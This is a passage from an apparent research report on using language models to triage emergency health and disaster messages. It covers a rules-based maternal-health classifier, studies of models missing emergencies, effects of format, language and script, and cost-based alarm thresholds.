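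Jagga and colleagues compared four versions of the classifier on 427 queries kept aside for testing, 147 of which were emergencies. All four used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same English translations. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Sensitivity | Precision | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of danger signs, model decides | 56.5% | 65.4% | 64 | 44 |
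| Written rules, model decides | 83.7% | 58.6% | 24 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, rules decide | 81.0% | 62.6% | 28 | 71 |
| Model extracts symptoms and context, rules decide | 81.0% | 62.0% | 28 | 73 |

Replacing the list with rules raised sensitivity from 0.565 to 0.837 using the same model. The new version caught 40 more emergencies but also raised 43 more false alarms. Some of the improvement may come from flagging more messages, since total alarms rose from 127 to 210. But the new version was clearly not adding alarms at random, because nearly half of the additional alarms were real emergencies, compared with 21% of the messages that the first version had left unflagged. Measuring how much the rules contributed would require adjusting the first version until it also flagged 210 messages.

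The rules and the reference labels also come from the same organisation and follow the same protocol. The test therefore measures how well each version reproduces Noora's definition of an emergency. That is what Noora needs, but another service could not assume it would get the same sensitivity.

### The model reads and the rules decide

In the final design, the language model identifies symptoms but no longer decides whether a message is an emergency. Suppose a pregnant woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", which is Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving". The system first translates the message into English. The model then looks for symptoms from a fixed vocabulary, in which clinicians have matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms, and should find "reduced fetal movement". It also extracts any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy.

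A separate program then applies the rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile. Reduced movement of the baby is not an emergency in the first three months of pregnancy, when a woman would not normally feel it move, but it is one after that. The program always returns the same label for the same inputs.

This design had a sensitivity of 0.810 (95% confidence interval 0.741 to 0.871), compared with 0.837 (0.776 to 0.891) when the model applied the rules itself. Precision was 0.620 and 0.586 respectively, and the intervals overlap for both measures. The test therefore does not show that either version is more accurate, and the separate program costs about 1.5 times as much per query. Extracting context from the message also brought no measurable gain, though some rules need that context.

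Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report a much larger benefit from a similar division of work. Their model picks a telephone triage guideline and answers its questions about the patient, and the first "yes" determines the level of care. The system's accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for a language model queried directly. But the system both supplies the guidelines and takes the final decision away from the model, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Noora's test separated the two changes and found that almost all of the gain came from supplying the rules.

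### Tracing an error to its source

The separate program let Noora find out why a message got the wrong label. One query in the validation set, which the team used during development, reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted "severe hypertension" and recognised that the woman was pregnant, but no alarm followed because the rule for severe hypertension covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and this patient was enrolled for general health. Clinicians could fix this by extending the rule to all pregnancies, without changing the model's instructions.

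In another case the rules were correct, but the model made an extraction error. Someone asked what to do if there is swelling on the baby's lungs in the fifth month of pregnancy. The model extracted "breathing difficulty", as if the mother were short of breath, and the rule for breathlessness raised a false alarm. The error went to the engineers, who had to make the model extract only symptoms that the patient reports.

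With the first classifier, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time to find such mistakes. Any change to the instructions could also affect unrelated messages, so the team repeated the full evaluation each time. A new rule affects only messages with the relevant symptoms and context, but it can still be a bad rule. One existing rule flagged any prolonged bleeding after a birth and had to be narrowed. Since the program needs only the extracted symptoms and context, Noora could run each proposed rule on past messages with little computation to see how many alarms it would add.

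### Results in use

Noora began using the new system in June 2026. It has since triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. They did not report more missed emergencies than before, although they may not notice all of them. Clinicians have added 48 rules.

The 17.8% is much lower than the 38% of alarms that were false in the test, but the two figures probably describe different mixtures of messages. In the test, the system flagged 26% of the non-emergencies. In live use it has flagged 18.7% of all messages, so it must be flagging a smaller share of non-emergencies, perhaps because everyday messages are easier or because the clinicians have improved the rules. Nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure, and they plan to check the nurses' corrections.

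On the test queries, the system's sensitivity was about the same as the estimate for Noora's second clinician, and its precision was lower. Even with similar sensitivity, the system and a clinician can make different mistakes. Two clinicians mostly disagree about borderline cases, but the system missed a clear danger sign, a blood pressure of 167 in pregnancy, because of how the patient was enrolled.

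The system also cannot flag a symptom that is missing from its vocabulary. One woman wrote that she had completed nine months of pregnancy and that the date of her operation had passed. The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so the model extracted no symptom and the system classified the message as a non-emergency. A model that classifies messages directly might recognise a danger that nobody listed.

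Gaps in written rules can cause the same error repeatedly. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, testers ran patient cases through a symptom checker 390 times. It assigned too low an urgency in 25 of those trials, all from the same four cases. In two of these cases, the checker didn't ask the necessary questions because of gaps in its medical content.

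Many of Noora's rules depend on the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age, so the label can also be wrong if the message leaves this out and the stored profile is empty or out of date. Nurses know to ask for the missing fact, but the system does not do so. Noora has not yet measured whether the triage improves patients' health. It plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service, which may show whether families benefit but will not isolate the effect of the classifier.

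## How often language models misjudge urgency, and what changes the result

Noora's model caught far more emergencies when given written rules to follow. The form of the answer, the language of the message and the choice of test cases can also change a result this much, so an error rate describes one model on one set of messages in one format. The widely reported figure that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies is an example of how much a result can depend on these details.

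### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, on January 7, 2026. The main test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* ran from January 9 to 11. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini.

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers.

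The prompt required a short explanation and one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It instructed the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Half of the vignettes had a single correct urgency level. Among these, ChatGPT Health correctly classified 93% of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those that needed one within 24–48 hours. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases, correctly classifying 35% of the stay-at-home cases and 48% of the emergencies. In the other 52% of emergencies, patients who followed its advice would have waited a day or two to see a doctor.

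Remarks playing down the symptoms had a detectable effect only in borderline cases, those with two acceptable levels. In these cases, the answer shifted in 13.3% of the variants with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, according to the study's peer review file, so the remarks seem to have made the answers less stable without consistently making them less urgent. Race and gender had no detectable effect, although the test was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between Black and white patients.

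ChatGPT Health is also meant to show some users a notice about the US suicide crisis line. In one scenario, in which a person with suicidal thoughts had identified a method, the notice appeared in all 16 variants when the message described only symptoms, and in none when it also included laboratory results and vital signs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the study, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The full counts look more erratic than inverted. Across seven scenarios, the notice appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the person had a method, 23 of 96 when the person had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 when the thoughts were passive.

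### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% is 33 missed emergencies in 64 answers, all from four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A reviewer for the journal objected that the variants mostly did not change the answers, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests.

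By a rough calculation, the margin of error around the 52% miss rate would be about 12 percentage points either way if the 64 answers were independent. But the answers came from variants of only four vignettes, and the tool's miss rates on those vignettes were 81%, 94%, 31% and 0%. If those four rates are treated as a random sample of emergencies, the margin is about 70 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The test shows that ChatGPT Health could repeatedly miss certain emergencies, but four vignettes are too few to estimate what share of all emergencies it would miss.

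After the reviewer raised the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 answers. They ran this test later, on January 27, so OpenAI may have updated the tool between the two tests. Combining the two sets gives a miss rate of 17%, but that figure generalizes no better than the first set's 52%, because it depends on how many cases of each kind the team wrote. If one emergency in ten resembled the four emergencies tested first and the rest were textbook cases, the rate would be about 5%.

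Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. The tool's explanations fit that account. Some of its ketoacidosis answers named the condition but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, citing stable vital signs. Its asthma answers treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Alternatively, the tool may have identified the danger but set too high a threshold for calling it an emergency, which would depend on how it weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. Two conditions are too few to decide between these interpretations.

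OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model. Researchers can test the first claim by asking about the same cases in a different way.

### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the 60 vignettes: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the version of each vignette without the added remark or obstacle.

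Each model received every case in four formats. The first was the original prompt, unchanged. The second kept the original description but removed the rules about how to answer, so the model replied freely. The third reworded the case as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and also allowed a free reply. The fourth used the same reworded message but required a single letter. Two AI judges converted the free replies into letters.

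The format made a modest difference over all 60 vignettes, where 79% to 84% of answers were within the accepted range, but a very large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows the share of answers scored as missed emergencies, using the average of the two judges' scores for free replies.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Original wording, free reply | Patient's wording, free reply | Patient's wording, one letter |
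|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 81% | 0% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The first column covers all 16 variants, while the others cover only the plain one. On the plain variants, ChatGPT Health missed one of four emergencies. That 25% is the closest comparison to the six models' 17%, but it comes from only four answers.

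The free replies to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case help explain the jump from 0% to 63%. The models typically told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis and advised them to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-letter scale has no level for "today". The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often chose C, which counts as a missed emergency. Every free reply scored as a miss received a C.

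By a keyword count, 60% of free-form replies to the rewritten vignettes made going to the emergency department depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation, the patient might answer, and the advice could change, but the patient might also have no glucose meter or stop reading after "be seen today". A test with only one message can't show which of these would happen.

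Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new answer for each format, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the models' advice changed or only the way it was scored. A model asked for one letter may have given more urgent advice than it gave in prose. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same reply in both ways.

Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make their answers less urgent. In an earlier experiment, the team wrote its own asthma case, for which emergency care was the correct answer, and ran it 25 times per model in each format. With a forced letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could reply freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time in both formats. Because the forced letter made some answers less urgent in this case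 but more urgent in the ketoacidosis case, no general correction for format would work for both.

### What the format does not explain

The asthma case with measurements suggests that the systems really do differ. ChatGPT Health and the six models received the same prompt, but ChatGPT Health missed 13 of the case's 16 variants, including the plain one, while the six models missed none in 12 answers. The cause could be the smaller model behind ChatGPT Health or the way OpenAI set up the product. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, which missed 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. All of its misses were on symptoms-only cases.

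The reference label for the asthma cases is disputed. In the version with measurements, the patient has low oxygen, a weak peak flow and raised carbon dioxide, which the original team, citing guidelines, read as a sign of impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version removes those readings but keeps the emergency label. A physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma cases needed emergency department care, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. This is one clinician's opinion on a small sample, and it conflicts with the judgment of three physicians who worked from guidelines. But if the auditor is right, most of the 33 original misses were reasonable advice.

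The replication's 17% could also be too low, because it comes only from plain variants, which leave out remarks that play down the symptoms. In a separate check on the symptoms-only cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied most when such a remark was present. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 variants.

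For a service that sorts messages, the one-letter results are more relevant than the free replies, because its software needs a label. The service can still change the labels or the instructions. A "same day" label would fit much of the conditional advice, and a clinic might handle those messages safely. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient had to be seen, 90.0% of its answers fell within the accepted range, although they ran this version only once.

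Newer models still miss some breathing emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions, with 50 responses from each to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of them (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). These samples are small. Even if the 50 responses were independent, 4 misses would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The cases also differ from the asthma vignettes, so we cannot tell from these figures whether models have improved since January.

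### Psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, mostly in March 2026. An AI model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and the chatbot chose one of four urgency levels. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%; 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors at all levels, 97.1% were overestimates of urgency, the opposite of the pattern found with ChatGPT Health.

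Two models accounted for most of the misses. Qwen3-235B missed 8 of 28 emergencies and Llama 4 Maverick missed 6. Seven of the chatbots missed none, but the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies generally raised more false alarms. The table shows this for six of the chatbots in cases that needed an assessment within 24–48 hours.

| Chatbot | Emergencies missed | 24–48-hour cases labelled as emergencies |
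|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Grok-4 | 1 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 28 | 2 of 28 |

GPT-5.4 identified all 28 emergencies, but this is less impressive because it also classified three-quarters of the cases one urgency level lower as emergencies. With only 28 emergencies in the sample, its true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

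The chatbots were better at ranking cases by urgency than at choosing the level. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot. A rule could, for example, move some labels down a level, but it never reversed the order of two cases. They applied the rules to reworded messages about the same vignettes. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. Much of the error therefore came from where the chatbots drew the lines between levels. The rules might work less well on new cases, since the test changed only the wording.

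Some of the apparent excess caution came from the reference labels. The team set these labels when it created the vignettes, and the clinicians who later rated the cases often chose a more urgent level. Measured against the clinicians' level in cases where at least 75% of them agreed, 85% of the chatbots' errors overstated the urgency, and the chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies. Two clinicians chose the same level for a case 63.1% of the time, not much more often than a clinician and a chatbot did (58.2%). However, the study recorded a specialty for 12 of the 50 clinicians, and only one of those was a psychiatrist.

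The 23 misses came from nine vignettes. Seven chatbots missed a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Five missed a person with dementia and sudden confusion who was wandering, aggressive and refusing food and critical medicine. The chatbots usually described the danger accurately, then justified a lower urgency level by noting that the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. They seem to have checked for a few well-known signs of a psychiatric emergency and given too little weight to a person's inability to stay alive without help. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but a service can still use this pattern to choose cases for its own tests.

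Some misses can't be explained this way. Llama 4 Maverick assigned the 24–48-hour level to a person who had tried to force their way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife while hearing voices that gave commands. In another case, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B both recommended immediate hospital care for a confused man found on a main road in freezing weather, but assigned the 24–48-hour label. A person reading the full answer would probably notice the contradiction, but software that used only the label would have no way to detect it.

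When the team asked for one sentence of advice instead of one of the four levels, the chatbots caught 96.2% of psychiatric emergencies, slightly more than before. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, free replies had greatly increased the measured miss rate. The difference may be that the psychiatric messages, with a median length of 564 words, were meant to contain every fact needed to judge urgency. The ketoacidosis case with measurements also produced no misses in any format. Format seems to matter most when a message leaves the urgency unclear, which is common in real messages because few people in distress write such complete and orderly accounts.

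The bias towards caution does not appear in every psychiatric test. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, all rated cases too low more often than too high. ChatGPT rated 10.0% of cases too low and 7.8% too high, while Doubao rated 22.2% too low and 11.1% too high. A service for older people that relied on the 97.1% figure could be seriously misled.

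### The language and script of the message

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested whether a model judges the same warning differently in different languages. They selected 100 disaster scenarios written by an AI model, used translation software to put them into 29 other languages, and asked Meta's Llama 3.2 to rate their urgency. One scenario warned of a major gas leak in a residential area and called for evacuation teams at once. The model gave it these labels:

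| Language | Label |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Latin American Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not Urgent |

The example is alarming, but it doesn't show how a leading model would treat an emergency message in Amharic. Llama 3.2 is a small model that officially supports only eight languages. In a separate translation test in the same study, its smallest version scored 1.4 from Amharic into English, on a scale where anything below 20 means significant information is lost. The model may have been unable to read the warning. The translation could also have weakened the warning, because the translation software was a reduced version of a larger system and nobody checked the Amharic.

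Human raters were much more consistent than the models. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. But a few scenarios rated "Critical" in English were rated "Not Urgent" in translation, which suggests that some translations had lost the urgency. The raters were graduate students without training in emergency response.

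In the 14 languages where the model gave a usable label at least 80% of the time, it tended to choose "Medium" or above, so its errors were not mainly towards less urgency. It changed 51.5% of the scenarios it had labelled "Medium" in English to "High" when they were translated. In the other languages it often refused to answer or gave something other than a label, so a service would need a rule that sends those messages to a person.

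Script matters as well as language. Many people in India type their own language in Roman letters, as in the Hindi message about a baby not moving. *Script Gap* tested whether models could classify 3,153 real messages about pregnancy and newborn care as "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, and 82% of the Hindi ones were in Roman letters.

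The study's main measure was weighted F1. For one label, F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving common labels more weight. This score was up to 24 points lower for messages in Roman letters than for those in the language's own script, with the largest gaps in Nepali. The average gap was between 1 and 8 points for the stronger models.

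The gap in catching emergencies was much smaller. Averaged over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-80B, the results for real emergencies were:

| Label given to real emergencies | English | Own script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |

The models failed to flag about a third of emergencies in either script. With Roman letters, they mainly chose "insufficient information" more often. Emergencies in Roman letters are less likely to be dismissed than those in the language's own script if a nurse promptly reads every message with that label, but slightly more likely to go without help if those messages wait. The larger fall in weighted F1 comes mostly from harmless messages, which the models more often called unclear or urgent when they were in Roman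 letters.

The study's estimate of nearly 2 million extra errors at the partner organisation comes from applying the average gap to the 56% of 41 million people assumed to write in Roman letters. This assumes that everyone the organisation has reached sent one message, and it counts a diet question marked "insufficient information" as an error in the same way as a missed haemorrhage.

Because people who write in Roman letters might also ask about different things, the team translated 453 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, into both scripts. Weighted F1 was still 5.4 points lower on average in Roman letters, so the script itself has an effect. An analysis of one model's written reasoning suggested that the cause of errors varies by language. In most of its wrong answers to real Hindi messages, the model interpreted the message correctly but chose the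 wrong label, while in Telugu and Kannada it had usually misinterpreted the message.

Converting the messages back to their own script helped GPT-4o detect more emergencies only when it was done selectively. A prompt telling the model to convert every message and reason through it step by step raised weighted F1 on Roman-letter messages from 75.9% to 77.7%, but lowered sensitivity to emergencies from 64.3% to 51.7%. A service that watched only the overall score would therefore have adopted a more dangerous system. Using the same prompt only on messages first labelled "insufficient information" raised sensitivity to 69.3%, though GPT-4o still missed about three emergencies in ten.

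### Requests for help in a disaster

Posts during disasters are short, and most are not requests for help. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 76,484 English tweets from 19 disasters, each with one of ten labels. A hypothetical post about a grandmother who can't climb the stairs would probably be labeled "requests or urgent needs".

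With instructions but no examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, found 68% of the posts in the urgent needs category. Its precision was only 10%, so a rescue team would read nine irrelevant flagged posts for each real request. Showing the model similar labelled posts raised precision to 23% but lowered the share of urgent posts it found to 61%. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled posts, which raised F1 for urgent needs from 0.34 with examples alone to 0.62.

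Rarity only partly explains why models misclassify urgent posts. Posts about missing or found people were the rarest, at 358 in the whole collection, yet the model with examples found 71% of them with 60% precision. Urgent needs are harder to distinguish from similar categories. "They need water at the school" could come from someone trapped there or from a volunteer collecting donations, and the model often confused requests with posts about relief efforts. The reference label is sometimes debatable too. On posts from the ten most commonly confused pairs of categories, GPT-4's answer matched the label only 22% of the time.

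The fine-tuned model labelled 79.6% of all posts correctly, but its F1 was 0.62 for posts about urgent needs, compared with 0.93 for posts about injured or dead people. Posts about casualties help officials understand the scale of a disaster, but a report of deaths may describe people whom rescuers can no longer help. The score for urgent needs is therefore more important to a rescue service.

Han and colleagues trained and tested the model on different posts from the same disasters, so their results do not show how much accuracy it would lose in a new one. It could have learned the names of particular storms and towns, or wording from widely copied posts. Measuring the loss would require testing the model on disasters left out of the training data entirely. The mix of posts also changes between disasters. Hurricanes supplied about half of the posts about rescue and donations, while earthquakes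 had a larger share of sympathy messages. Precision could therefore fall in the next disaster even if the model classified each kind of post as accurately as before.

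## Setting the alarm threshold from the costs of error

Every classifier needs a threshold for deciding which messages raise an alarm, and many of the chatbots' errors in the psychiatric test came from where they set it. A service can calculate where to set the threshold if it has the probability that each message is an emergency and can state how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

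### The break-even probability

Suppose a message has probability $p$ of being an emergency. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed emergency and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Without an alarm, the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$, because silence does harm only if the message is an emergency. With an alarm, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

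The alarm threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a missed emergency to the cost of a false alarm. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Taking the cost of a false alarm as 1, a message with a 30% probability of being an emergency has an expected cost of 6 if the system raises no alarm and 0.7 if it does. At 3%, the expected costs are 0.6 and 0.97, so the system should not raise an alarm. A ratio of 1 to 1 gives a threshold of 50%, so a program that picks the more likely label weights the two errors equally.

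The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out a person's cost ratio from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Pauker and Kassirer published the rule for medical treatment in 1980. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. Here, the cost of a miss is the benefit that help would have brought, so that cost is low when nobody could have saved the patient.

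### Two settings of one classifier

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the system flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the area measures only how well the classifier ranks messages, it isn't enough to choose a threshold.

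Setting A in the table is the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 200 emergencies. Setting B uses the same classifier with a much lower threshold, which gives a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Setting | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 500 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
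| A | 10 | 980 | 1,180 | 5,980 |
| B | 2 | 2,450 | 2,490 | 3,450 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, A costs less than half as much as B. B catches 8 more emergencies but raises 1,470 more false alarms, or about 184 per extra emergency, so B is better only if the cost ratio is above about 184. The break-even rule gives the same result, because only 0.5% of the 1,478 extra messages that B flags are emergencies, far below the 4.8% needed to justify an alarm at 20 to 1. The intermediate setting described earlier, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, has a lower cost than both A and B at ratios between about 163 and 245.

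The best setting also depends on the base rate, $b$. At the best point on a smooth ROC curve, the slope is:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

With a cost ratio of 20 and a base rate of 2%, the required slope is 2.45, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 2.45 points of sensitivity. Moving from A to B adds only 0.27 points for each. On a line where 20% of messages are emergencies, the required slope falls to 0.2, and B becomes the better setting at the same cost ratio. The break-even probability is still 4.8%, but many more messages exceed it. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, which compared triage tools for injured patients in England, identified four optimal tools and concluded that the choice between them depends on the base rate and on how a service weighs the two errors.

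### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, combines both kinds of error in a single score called net benefit. If $n$ is the number of messages, $TP$ the number of emergencies caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $t$ the threshold:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 1/21, the last fraction is 1/20, so 20 false alarms cancel out one emergency caught. Setting A has a net benefit of 0.0190 − 0.0049 = 0.0141, which is equivalent to catching 141 emergencies per 10,000 messages with no false alarms. Setting B scores about 0.0076. Flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging everything scores −0.029, which is worse than having no system. At a base rate of 2%, flagging everything beats flagging nothing only if the cost ratio is above 49.

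*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that net benefit and expected cost rank settings in the same order at any one threshold. Net benefit has the advantage that a decision curve can show it over a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about the exact ratio of error costs can see whether their disagreement affects the choice of setting. The same paper recommends averaging only over the range that matters, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%. The area under the ROC curve covers every threshold, including ones that no emergency service would use.

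### The cost ratio behind a model's decisions

A language model asked for a label has to trade missed emergencies against false alarms, even without instructions on how to weigh them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested whether this hidden trade-off could explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. They reused the vignettes from the original test. For each case, one query asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs, and another asked for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department.

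A model's answers imply a cost ratio. If it says "yes" to nearly every case it rates as more than 10% likely to be an emergency and "no" to nearly every case below that, it is acting as though a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Yamin and colleagues used a statistical model to find the break-even probability that best fitted each language model's decisions. In most conditions, this single number correctly predicted 80% to 100% of those decisions.

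The tests covered two OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4), two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three reasoning levels, which set how much text it could write to itself before answering, for a total of 18 configurations. The main analysis used 576 case variants, 64 of them emergencies, and excluded the borderline cases.

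All the models ranked these cases very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, but their default decisions differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all with high reasoning and no stated priorities, caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%. Even a model with the worst of both figures, 94% and 28%, would outperform ChatGPT Health on these cases at any cost ratio above about 3.

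The high AUROC warrants some caution because it is based on the same 64 emergencies that made the original 52% so uncertain, all variants of four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. On a larger set of 1,248 variants, which added textbook emergencies and also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.94.

### Telling a model the ratio

Yamin and colleagues then added a cost ratio to the decision query, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit. They tried seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At ratios of 5 and 10, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies in the main set without raising more false alarms. Across all the models, changing the ratio moved decisions along most of the ROC curve, up to a sensitivity of about 100%.

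GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it when reasoning was turned off. The two Claude models always adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but by too little, especially when the stated cost ratio was extreme. Giving the models the threshold itself ("at least 0.09") instead of the costs made little difference.

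Liu and colleagues found much weaker control in four older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models read the records of 768 patients and predicted "high" or "low" risk of diabetes, with 11 cost ratios and three wordings of the instruction. A model should move towards "high" when the cost of a miss rises and towards "low" when the cost of a false alarm rises. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both. They were the two larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the instruction was reworded. With one rewording, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards "low" as the stated cost of a miss rose. Several combinations shifted the same way whichever cost rose, as if they were reacting to a bigger number regardless of what it measured.

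These models answered without reasoning first, which may explain much of the contrast with Yamin's results. Small models without reasoning are cheap and fast, so emergency services may well want to use them. A service that controls the threshold through the prompt should therefore test several ratios and wordings, and find out what the model does when the ratio is missing. With no ratio stated, the four models flagged between 51% and 72% of patients without the diabetes label. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes training a model to check, before it decides, whether either cost is missing from the prompt.

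### The gap that no threshold explains

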